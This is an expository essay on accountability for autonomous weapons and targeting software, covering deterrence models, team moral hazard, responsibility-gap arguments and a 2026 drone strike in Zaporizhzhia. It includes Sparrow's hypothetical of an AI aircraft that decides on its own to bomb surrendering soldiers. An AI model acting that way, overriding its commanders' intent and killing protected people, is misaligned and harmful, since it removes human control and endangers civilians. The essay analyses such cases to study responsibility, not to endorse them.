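# Accountability for Military AI as Deterrent, Legal Duty and Moral Principle

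## What accountability is for, and what delegating to machines changes

Accountability for military AI concerns who must answer, and to whom, when armed forces let software choose or recommend targets, and what consequences those people can face if their answer is unsatisfactory. The subject draws on law, moral philosophy and the study of government.

People expect accountability to serve three purposes in war. Credible punishment should deter officers and officials from conduct they would otherwise find worthwhile. Investigations, trials and reparations should make states keep their legal agreements. And a judgement on a particular person should settle who is morally responsible. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, a single trial can serve all three purposes. Other soldiers hear of the sentence, the state meets its treaty duty to prosecute, and the blame falls on the soldier who fired. When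 software picks the target, prosecutors may find no such person to put on trial, and a response that serves one purpose may not serve the others.

### What the word means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper from public administration research, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. The actor need not end up being penalised, and the penalty need not be legal; a ruined career counts. A general who faces a court martial over an air strike has therefore given an account in this sense even if the court acquits, but one who only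 reads out a statement and leaves without taking questions has not.

People are questioned after they act, but those who expect to be questioned often change what they do beforehand. Bovens counts this anticipation as part of what accountability is about, and deterrence depends on it entirely.

Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, means that a person deserves blame or praise, whether or not anyone imposes a penalty. A commander whose army never investigates him may be morally responsible for a massacre but accountable to nobody. Conversely, an organisation can hold people accountable for a process whose design they cannot alter, as *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out. Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation for a harm, and it may fall on a state or a company as well as on a person. A ministry that pays a bereaved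 family but explains nothing has met a liability without giving an account.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler objects to the way engineers often treat traceability as accountability. Traceability means being able to reconstruct, from a system's logs and data, how it reached an output. Filler thinks AI systems may well leave better records than a frightened human does. Investigators might learn from these records which object the software matched to its target description. Whether anyone should have launched the weapon there is a separate question, and a human being has to answer for that decision.

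### The case for personal accountability

*Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is an early full statement of why accountability matters for autonomous weapons. It gives the usual account of deterrence, in which rational people weigh the expected consequences of an offence against the benefit, and so need to know in advance that punishment is possible. Citing the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, the report adds that more certain consequences are associated with fewer offences.

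Punishment also serves retribution, which Human Rights Watch understands largely as something owed to the victim. By convicting someone, a court acknowledges that the dead had rights and that someone violated them. Naming the individual offender also keeps the blame off whole peoples, which makes revenge less likely and reconciliation easier. Unlike deterrence, retribution makes sense only if the convicted person deserves to be punished, so a court must first judge correctly whether they do.

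The Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I also oblige states to prosecute grave breaches, such as wilfully targeting civilians or launching an attack knowing it would be disproportionate, and human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy. States themselves are responsible for stopping and repairing breaches attributable to them. Human Rights Watch expected that lawyers could fairly easily establish the responsibility of the state that used the weapon, and it concentrated on the accountability of persons.

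Human Rights Watch saw a serious difficulty in holding individuals accountable. When a soldier commits a war crime that his commander had no reason to expect, a court can still convict the soldier. If a machine takes the soldier's place, that option disappears, because the machine has no intentions, cannot suffer and learns nothing from a sentence. The commander, meanwhile, may have foreseen nothing. Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban such weapons. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues instead that the existing doctrines of command responsibility and state responsibility are enough, and Filler holds that any gap results from a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution. Part of the disagreement is about whether a responsibility gap can exist at all, meaning a harm that calls for blame but for which no human can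 fairly be blamed.

One way around this difficulty would be to compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. Under a no-fault scheme, like the one the United States runs for vaccine injuries, a family would have to show only that the weapon harmed them. Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to this. It also noted that such schemes exist to keep risky but socially valuable products in use, and it saw no good reason to treat autonomous weapons as such products. Its main objection was that compensation without a finding of fault does little to deter, assigns no moral blame, and does not recognise that someone wronged the victim.

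The objection is strong on blame and recognition but slightly overstated on deterrence. The same report concedes that civil damages deter to some degree, and a government that had to pay for every civilian its weapons killed would have at least some reason to buy weapons that kill fewer of them. A better objection is that the treasury pays the damages, and the commander who launched the weapon may never see the bill.

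### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

Much of the argument since 2015 has been about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on these weapons, describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), uses much the same description and stresses that the technology can be crude. Landmines qualify, and so do the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A system does not qualify just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined.

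A decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets for a human who then decides. The ICRC leaves such software out of its paper on autonomous weapons, and diplomats have mostly discussed the weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that growing attention to decision support makes it necessary to work out where these systems fit in policy discussions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that a criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another, so worries about autonomous weapons may not all apply to decision support.

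Accountability depends most on when the last human decision happens. With decision support, a person approves the target after seeing the software's recommendation, so a court or inquiry can question that person about that target. But an officer who approves a long list without checking it has decided in name only, and Filler compares trusting an algorithm in this way to ordering fire on an unverified report. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes before the software selects a target. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. A court or inquiry can still question the user, but only about the decision to deploy the weapon.

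That shifts attention back to the people who made the weapon what it is. Legislators fund it and set limits on its use. A procurer writes the specification and accepts the finished product. Developers train the software to recognise targets and decide what it does when something fails. Testers report how the weapon behaves in realistic conditions. The draft GGE on LAWS text would also have states carry out legal reviews. A commander then chooses to use the weapon in a particular place, and an operator launches it and watches it for as long as it can be observed.

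Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person in proportion to what they did. Armed forces are used to holding the top person to account. Filler recalls that the US Navy relieves a captain whose ship has a negligent collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin. Bovens considers judging each person by their own contribution the most morally adequate approach. It is also the most laborious, because someone has to find out who did what, and an organisation under suspicion has little reason to help. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a polemical paper, goes further and argues that spreading responsibility across designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders becomes a means of evading it.

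### The law of war and the fuel-tank case

International humanitarian law imposes three basic duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions requires them to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing the means and timing of the attack. The law therefore tolerates some civilian deaths, and a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation.

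Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy fuel tanks that supply an enemy unit. The operator gives it a search area and a type of target, launches it and follows it over a video link. Enemy jamming cuts the link, but the drone carries on, as its developers designed it to. Its software steers it into a building where civilians are sheltering, which nobody on the commander's side had chosen as a target.

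Once the link is gone, this drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects and strikes targets without an operator intervening. If the operator had marked a particular tank before launch, and the software had only flown there and locked on, the ICRC's definition would not cover the drone on that basis, but the people in the building would be no better off. The design is plausible. Human Rights Watch noted in 2015 that advocates of such weapons often cite the ability to keep operating after communications fail as an advantage.

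Something very like this invented example has happened. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks and had no link to it in flight, and that it failed to clear a building and blew up near sheltering civilians. The supply chain extended beyond the military. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone's Nvidia minicomputer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

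In the case of the invented commander, someone who cares about deterrence would ask whose decision a penalty could have changed, and whether that person knew beforehand that they could be penalized. The commander might have waited, or used a weapon that needs no communications link. Earlier, the developers could have made the drone turn back or land in open ground when it lost contact, and the procurer could have refused to buy one that did neither. Threatening only the commander with a penalty would not affect those earlier choices unless commanders started refusing the equipment.

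A lawyer checking whether the state had kept its agreements would first ask whether there was a breach. On the ICRC's reading, the attack starts when a human activates the weapon, and the commander must judge at that moment whether every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. The commander therefore had to allow for the jamming if it was foreseeable. The fuel tanks make that judgment harder, because a fuel tank may be a military objective only through its use, which can change between launch and impact. If there was a breach, the lawyer would then ask whether the state investigated, repaired the harm, prosecuted anyone who had committed a crime and fixed the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that after a jammed flight nobody may be able to verify what the drone detected or targeted, so the evidence may be thin.

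Moral blame depends on what each person knew and could control. It is easy to blame a commander who sent the drone after hearing that it strays when it loses its link, but much harder to blame one who relied on a clean test report. If the tester had hidden a bad result, most of the blame belongs to the tester. In that case, the state may still owe the families reparation, and the official best placed to prevent the next such strike may be a procurement officer who broke no rule and deserves no punishment.

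## How punishment deters, and what delegation does to the calculation

A penalty can prevent a strike only by changing what somebody decides beforehand. The eighteenth-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's first rule of punishment, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, is that it must outweigh the offender's profit from the offence. Otherwise the offender goes ahead and the state inflicts the punishment for nothing. Bentham also noticed that the profit usually comes sooner than the punishment and is more certain, so he wanted punishments to be more severe when they were less likely or more distant.

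Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, turned the idea into an economic model. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. For someone indifferent to risk, who minds a 50% chance of losing 10 exactly as much as a certain loss of 5, the model reduces to one line. Let p be the chance of punishment, S its severity, and b what the person gains by the act. The threat deters when

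p × S > b

All three have to be as the person sees them, since a penalty nobody expects changes nothing.

The chance of punishment is the chance that someone detects the offence, multiplied by the chance that investigators then attribute it to a particular person and the chance that a court then convicts that person. A commander who would gain 2 from an unlawful strike might put these chances at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which makes her chance of punishment 0.15. If the penalty for conviction is 20, her expected penalty is 3, which exceeds her gain, so she holds back.

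Now suppose she can leave the choice of target to an autonomous weapon. Investigators find the wreckage as often as before, but they struggle to tell whether her orders, the software or enemy jamming sent the weapon there, so the probability of attribution drops to 0.2.

| | Detection | Attribution | Conviction | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty (S = 20) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
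| She picks the target | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 |
| The weapon picks it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |

The threat no longer deters. To restore deterrence through severity alone, the state would have to raise S above 40. Perfect detection alone would not be enough, because it would raise the expected penalty only to 2, which equals the benefit. Raising attribution back above 0.4 would be enough without changing the sentence.

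These figures are invented, and delegation need not lower attribution. If Filler is right that AI systems may leave better records than a frightened human does, an army that kept its logs and gave them to investigators could deter more than it did before delegating. With detection at 0.8 and attribution still at 0.6, the expected penalty would be 4.8. The outcome depends largely on whether the logs survive the strike and who holds them afterwards.

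### Why harsher sentences are a poor substitute

In the formula, doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment, and it looks much cheaper. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. He thought the widespread belief that certainty deters more than severity implied that offenders like risk. He also mentioned that juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. That would undo the remedy in the example above. If raising S to 41 cut the chance of conviction from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected penalty would be about 1, where it started.

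The evidence from ordinary crime also suggests that certainty deters more than harshness. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) reported that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, while studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find a modest one at most. A later chapter by Nagin, also called *Deterrence*, narrowed the claim to the certainty of being caught, rather than the certainty or harshness of the punishment that follows.

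Several of the studies behind this are natural experiments. When young people in Florida turn 18, they move to the adult courts, where punishment is much more likely and more severe, yet researchers who followed individual crime histories found no detectable drop in offending at that birthday. Richmond, Virginia, sent felons caught with guns to federal court, where they faced far longer sentences, but gun homicides fell no more than comparisons with other cities would predict. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, since people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. However, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the value of the crimes avoided. The strongest result came from a randomized trial of ways to collect court fines, which found that the imminent threat of a short time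 in jail was very effective in getting people to pay. Nagin concludes that most of the deterrent effect comes from the first increments of punishment.

Part of the explanation is that criminals, as the Office of Justice Programs, an agency of the US Justice Department, points out, know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, so they may not notice when a legislature adds five years to a sentence. Another part is shame, since people who are arrested can lose their friends, standing and job before any court has passed sentence.

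None of these studies involved officers or procurement officials. Colonels probably know military law better than car thieves know criminal law, and they have careers to lose. Suppose our commander misses a promotion worth 12 if an investigation names her, whether or not a court convicts her. Even with attribution at 0.2, investigators name her one time in ten, and she then also faces an even chance of losing 20. Her expected penalty is 0.1 × (12 + 10) = 2.2, which is enough to deter her again without any change to the sentence. But this works only if investigators can identify who was responsible for the strike, which delegation may make harder. Whether wartime prosecutions have deterred abuses is a separate question with its own evidence.

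### Carelessness, and two ways to charge for it

People who misuse targeting software will often have no unlawful plan, but will be busy and skip a check. The same kind of calculation applies to them, with the time and effort of taking care in place of the benefit of the crime.

Suppose a commander loses 3 units in time and missed opportunity by checking a target. Without the check there is a 10% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 100 units, and with it the chance is 2%. The check therefore reduces the expected loss from disaster by 8, from 10 to 2. That is more than the 3 lost by checking, so anyone who cared about everybody's losses would make the check. But the commander may care only about the losses that fall on her. If she bears the loss from a disaster with probability q, the check reduces her expected loss by 8q, so she makes it only if 8q is more than 3, or q is more than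 0.375.

That figure is hard to reach. In the first example the chance of punishment was 0.15 even before delegation, and at that level the check saves her only 1.2. The state could make up the difference with a bigger penalty, but for a loss of 100 the penalty would have to exceed 250, or 750 once delegation had cut the chance to 0.05. Courts are unlikely to impose penalties that large on an officer for a lapse of attention.

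The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which she may have to pay even if she took care. Under a fault rule she pays only if she skipped the check. Checking then removes the whole expected loss of 10q, so she checks if 10q exceeds 3, which means q must exceed 0.3. On these figures the fault rule gives her slightly more reason to be careful, as long as the court can find out whether she checked. If it can establish a skipped check only half the time, she checks only when q exceeds 0.6, and strict liability works better.

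This suggests a fault rule for some systems and strict liability for others. Decision-support software can record whether an officer opened the imagery before approving a target and how long she looked at it, which gives a court evidence for judging fault. It is much harder to establish what a careful developer would have done about a kind of jamming that nobody had seen before, and under strict liability a court would not have to.

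Strict liability also affects whether people attack at all. Suppose an attack is worth 4 to the commander, and she is certain to pay whatever she owes. Under the fault rule, she spends 3 on the check and attacks, leaving civilians with an expected loss of 2. Under strict liability, she would have to cover that loss too, bringing her expected cost to 5, so she calls the attack off. Economists generally count this as an advantage, because an attack worth 4 should not happen if its total cost is 5. Some military lawyers would object that the law of war permits some attacks that harm civilians, and that a commander should not have to pay for obeying the law.

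The arithmetic also weakens Human Rights Watch's objection to no-fault compensation, because under strict liability the commander checks even if no one ever finds her at fault. If the state pays in her place, a defence ministry could still charge each payment to the programme that bought the weapon, so its managers would notice. Proposals for "war torts", under which states would pay for wartime harm to civilians, need an internal arrangement like this to deter as well as compensate.

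### The people a threat can reach

Roach (2016) points out in *Holding Killer Robots Accountable* that courts cannot deter a robot. Current targeting software does not weigh legal penalties. Developers could train it with a large numerical penalty for hitting anything that looks like a house, which might make it safer, but whether they do depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The threat of punishment therefore has to act on the people who build, buy and launch the weapon.

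Developers may need the weakest incentive of these groups. A fix that makes a drone turn back when it loses its link might cost 300 to design and go into 1,000 drones, each of which flies once. If the fix cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10% to 2%, as the commander's check did, it saves an average of 8 per flight, or 8,000 in total. A developer who bears a fraction q of the losses will design it if 8,000q exceeds 300, so q has to exceed only 0.0375, a tenth of what the commander needed. The threshold is lower because the developer's share of each loss adds up over 1,000 flights.

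It is hard to impose even that small share on the developer. Roach doubts that civil suits against programmers would do much, because a claimant would have to prove that the maker knew of the defect. Years may also pass between the design and the strike, and by then the developer may have changed firms and the procurement officer may have retired. Bentham proposed raising the punishment in proportion to the delay. NSI (2024), a research company, reviewed the research on deterrence and ranked the speed of punishment as less important than its likelihood but more important than its severity. Nagin is less sure that speed matters even in theory, since some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with.

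Failures can be detected, attributed and punished before anyone is hurt, while the people responsible are still in their jobs. A ministry can withhold payment when a drone fails its jamming test, and an official can lose her post for accepting one that was never given the test.

### When many people share the blame

A strike with an autonomous weapon has many contributors, and an outsider may see only the result. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this situation in firms, where team members choose how hard to work and outsiders can't observe their effort. He proved that if the members divide everything the team produces among themselves, no way of dividing it leads everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team as a whole.

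Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why sharing output among a team's members fails to deter slacking. If someone slacks off and output falls a little, nobody knows who did it, so a pay rule that deters slacking must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would gain by slacking. In a team of ten, the cuts must total about ten times the fall in output. But the team shares out exactly what it produces, so the cuts can only total the fall itself.

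The same problem arises with blame. Suppose four people (a developer, a tester, a procurer and a commander) each control a different source of error, and each can spend 3 on a check that reduces the chance of a loss of 100 by 8 percentage points. All four checks are worth making, because each reduces the expected loss by 8. But if the four share any loss equally, each check saves the person who makes it only 2, which is less than the 3 they spend, so nobody checks.

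Holmstrom's solution is an outsider who can impose penalties that need not add up to the loss. If all four owe the full 100 whenever the loss occurs, each saves 8 by checking, so everybody checks. The penalties total 400 for a loss of 100, but a state can impose whatever penalties its law allows. A large number of contributors therefore defeats deterrence when the forum divides a fixed amount of punishment among them, but not by itself.

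Punishing everyone also means punishing people who were careful. If the chance of the loss was 40% to begin with, it is still 8% after all four have checked, and if the loss happens anyway, each of them owes 100. People who dislike risk may not accept those terms, and *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's result does not generally hold for them. The paper found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the team when output is low, can succeed in more cases than any other scheme that balances its budget, though a court martial seems unlikely to adopt it.

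Courts are reluctant to punish the innocent, and *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler 2024) models the effect of this reluctance on teams. The person in charge sees that a project has failed but not whose fault it was, and she will blame only someone who was really responsible. If she has made the whole team responsible, she cannot single anyone out, so she blames nobody. The members know this in advance and do nothing. Naming one person as responsible beforehand solves the problem if the others are immune from blame, since otherwise the naming has no effect, and if the person named can get the others to help. When luck also affects the outcome, the person in charge has to accept that she will sometimes blame someone who was not really responsible.

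This fairly describes why the US Navy's treatment of its captains works. A captain knows that she will be blamed, and she can give orders to everyone on the ship. A commander with a drone has less control, because she cannot order a developer at a private company to rewrite the code. An army would probably do better to make a programme manager answerable for design and testing and a commander answerable for the launch. It would then need a way to tell their failures apart, or each would blame the other. A signed record of the conditions in which the testers flew the drone would help a great deal. If the commander launched it into jamming that the record excluded, the failure would be hers.

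Logicians have reached a related result with a thinner notion of responsibility, on which a person is responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it. In an example from *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories pollute the water and the fish die, but no factory acting alone could have saved them, so none is responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when everyone can see the earlier choices, a group avoids such gaps only if it elects one person to decide alone. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that groups of more than two need the same arrangement to avoid the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible at once.

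Weapons procurement looks more like the second problem than the first. Either the procurer or the commander could have prevented the strike, the procurer by refusing the drone and the commander by not launching it. This helps deterrence, because a strong enough threat against either of them would have prevented the strike.

### Too much deterrence

Bentham's fifth rule was that a punishment should never be more than the other rules require. Becker likewise thought that a state could reduce offences almost as far as it liked, but that the cost of catching and punishing people would eventually exceed the benefit. Punishment has a further drawback with military AI, because people who fear punishment may make worse choices that are safer for themselves.

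One such choice is to avoid a useful system. Suppose a conventional strike is expected to kill 10 civilians, and a strike with a new guidance system is expected to kill 6. Investigators pay close attention to the new system and would hold the commander accountable for half of any deaths it causes, but for only a fifth of the deaths from a conventional strike. She can then expect to be held accountable for 3 deaths if she uses the new system and 2 if she doesn't, so she chooses the conventional strike, even though it is expected to kill 4 more civilians.

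Fear of blame can also lead people to follow a machine's recommendation. Suppose an officer thinks the software's recommendation has a 30% chance of being wrong and her own judgement only a 15% chance. She has a 20% chance of being blamed if she follows the software and it is wrong, but a 60% chance if she overrules it and is wrong. Her overall chance of blame is therefore 6% if she follows the software and 9% if she overrules it, so she follows it even though she thinks it is twice as likely to be wrong. Laboratory experiments have tested whether delegating a decision reduces the blame people receive.

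Both errors come from punishing the same harm unequally. Bentham's third rule covers them fairly well. Under it, when someone has to choose between two offences, the punishment for the worse one must be heavy enough to make them prefer the lesser. An army that wanted officers to use their judgement would have to question those who accepted a bad recommendation as closely as those who rejected a good one. That would take more investigators, and Becker's point about cost applies to them too.

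### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove that once machines become autonomous enough, no system that assigns responsibility to individuals can meet four basic conditions, however good its audits and oversight.

They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares. Only those whose actions affected the outcome may have a share, and nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome. At least one share must be more than trivial, and the shares must add up to one, so that none of the responsibility is left over.

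Autonomy in their model has two main parts. Executive autonomy is the chance that a machine does something its human supervisor would not have approved. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the machine's beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two for each machine in a feedback loop with humans, where each side's actions affect what the other does next, and take the lowest product. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability greater than one minus that lowest product.

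In a loop of three members with an autonomy of 0.7, each member can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 0.3. Each member's share of responsibility is therefore also at most 0.3, and the shares total at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. In general, the conditions conflict when autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest loop. That threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that the feedback dies down instead of growing, and that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and its own policy. Their check on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirmed that the formula behaves as they derived it, but by their own account it does not show that the model describes real systems.

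The theorem has two serious problems, and neither has much to do with AI. The cap on shares fails even for a single human. If a gunner fires a shell knowing that it has a 10% chance of hitting a house, and it hits, his share of responsibility can be at most 0.1. He acted alone, so the other 0.9 is assigned to nobody, and the four conditions conflict even though no machine is involved. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that systems without feedback loops always satisfy all four conditions. Most people would say that the gunner is wholly responsible for a risk he chose to take.

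The other problem is that the proof's main lemma leaves out the base rate of the outcome. High autonomy limits how much a person can learn about an outcome from what they know of the machine, but not how likely the outcome was to begin with. If a type of targeting loop ends in a wrongful strike nine times out of ten, everyone involved can foresee such a strike with a probability of 0.9, however little they understand the machine. The paper's appendix has a term for this base rate, and without that term in the lemma, the limit on foresight does not follow.

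Even if accepted as stated, the theorem would miss many military cases. It doesn't cover a drone that loses its link and flies on, because nothing then passes between the drone and its operator. Nor does it cover the chain from developer to procurer to commander to drone, which contains no loop. Decision-support software can form a loop of two with an officer if it adjusts its recommendations to the officer's approvals during the same operation. But the threshold would be 0.5, and software that mostly proposes what the officer would have approved anyway has low executive autonomy and stays well below that. The case most likely to qualify is a swarm of drones that adapt to their operator's commands while the operator adapts to them.

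Deterrence should not require that the shares add up to one. Holmstrom's team works only when the penalties add up to more than the loss. Criminal courts do not divide a fixed quantity of guilt either, so two people who plan a murder together can both receive the full sentence. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, under which a court can make each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm. If a developer and a commander each expect to be held fully responsible for a bad strike, both have a full reason to prevent it.

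## Arguments over whether anyone is morally responsible

A threat of punishment can deter people who would not deserve to be punished. Blame, however, is fair only if the person was sufficiently involved in the harm, and philosophers usually set two conditions for this. The control condition is that the person could have chosen otherwise and that the outcome depended on that choice in the right way. The knowledge condition is that the person knew the relevant facts or should have known them. A driver whose brakes fail without warning cannot stop and had no reason to expect trouble, so nobody blames him for the crash. If a mechanic had told him that morning that the brakes were worn, he would deserve blame for setting out.

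### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines prevent both conditions from being met. With an ordinary machine, he argued, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle is normally responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because the user could not have expected that from what people know about candles. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle down a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, people treat the loss as an accident.

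No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn by trial and error to adjust to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot predict the wait for a particular trip. A better programmer could not have removed such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make them. If the lifts run on a neural network, engineers can test it but cannot tell from its numerical weights what it has learned. Programmers therefore lose control gradually as they move from writing each instruction, to training a network, to releasing a system that keeps learning where they cannot watch it. Matthias thought society could not do without such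 machines and so faced a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility could not close.

Matthias's argument is weakest in its treatment of statistics. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, that guarantees nothing about any one lift, and so does not help to decide who is responsible. But people are often responsible for harms they could foresee only as probabilities. A drunk driver who hits someone is responsible even though he did not know beforehand that he would hit anyone. A maker that knows how often its lifts go wrong knows much of what it needs to decide whether to sell them, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker that failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the lifts.

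His argument also fits the fuel-tank drone less well than it fits the lifts. The drone does not have to learn in flight. If the developers froze its software before delivery, testers could fly the same version several hundred times through jamming and count how often it strayed. They would then know roughly how often it would hit a building, though not which building it might hit. An army can also often attack a fuel dump with another weapon, or leave it alone.

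### Sparrow's argument

Matthias expected people to go on using learning machines, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that armies should not send sufficiently autonomous ones to war. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It has its own reasons for the attack, perhaps that prisoners are a burden to guard. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI is flying.

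1. An army may use a weapon only if people can normally hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold the programmers responsible for a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because they could neither control nor predict its choices.
3. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
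5. There is no other candidate.
6. So an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow rests the opening premise largely on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He accepts that in any war some deaths will be accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objects to weapons that by their nature make this lack of responsibility typical, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

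The families of the people in the building would want to know who sent the drone, and why. The commander could tell them, even if she had done nothing wrong. If the premise means only that somebody must be able to answer such questions, it is plausible and the fuel-tank strike satisfies it. If it means that somebody must deserve blame, Sparrow's rule would oddly forbid a weapon that killed civilians very rarely, and almost never through anyone's fault, while permitting a worse one that killed many more civilians, as long as somebody was always to blame.

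Sparrow allows exceptions to the premise about programmers. Negligent programmers are responsible, and if the makers warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. The developers of the fuel-tank drone controlled whether it would keep flying without a link and could predict the effect of letting it do so, even if they could not predict which building it would hit.

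The premise about the commander does not fit this drone either. Sparrow grants that if autonomy meant only unpredictability, launching the weapon would be like firing long-range artillery, and the commander would be responsible for shells that fell in the wrong place. But he objects that the makers of "smart" weapons advertise a machine that really chooses. In an interview, Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was such a machine. A person had decided to attack gas cylinders, decided to launch, and picked the petrol station to aim at. He compared the drone to Israel's Harpy, which flies around until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then crashes into it, and to an American missile that picks out the most valuable ship in a group. The UN experts' draft description of an autonomous weapon would probably cover all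 of these. Sparrow's 2007 argument therefore applies to far fewer weapons than the diplomats are discussing.

The premise that the machine itself cannot be held responsible holds. Sparrow argues that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moves other people, so that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die instead of a soldier would gain nothing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, adds that even the capacity to suffer would not be enough, since dogs feel pain but people do not hold a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

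### Child soldiers

Sparrow's argument requires a weapon independent enough to relieve humans of responsibility but not independent enough to bear any itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that this combination is incoherent. Sparrow had already argued in 2007 that child soldiers fit it. A child makes choices that the adults do not control, and is too young to be responsible for them. The problem is this rather than unreliability, since a child assassin may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

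In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) think the example supports the opposite conclusion. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings the children carried out. They accept that a responsibility gap can arise in other cases. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, they think nobody was fully responsible, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out. Simpson and Müller argue that giving a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is negligent, like handing a learner driver the car keys and staying at home, and that the negligent person is responsible for what follows.

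This is probably the best reply to Sparrow, but it depends on the weapon being unfit, as a child with a rifle obviously is. If a weapon had a better record than trained soldiers, a commander who sent it would not be negligent, and the comparison with Kony would give no reason to blame her.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, pointing out that they decide whether to deploy it. In the fuel-tank case, the commander could have saved everyone in the building by not deploying the drone. Himmelreich takes this as a step towards showing that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

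This kind of control is common, though. The driver who delivered the drone to the launch site could have saved the same people by refusing. The commander differs from him in her authority and in what she knew, so the reply addresses the control condition, but her responsibility still depends mostly on the knowledge condition.

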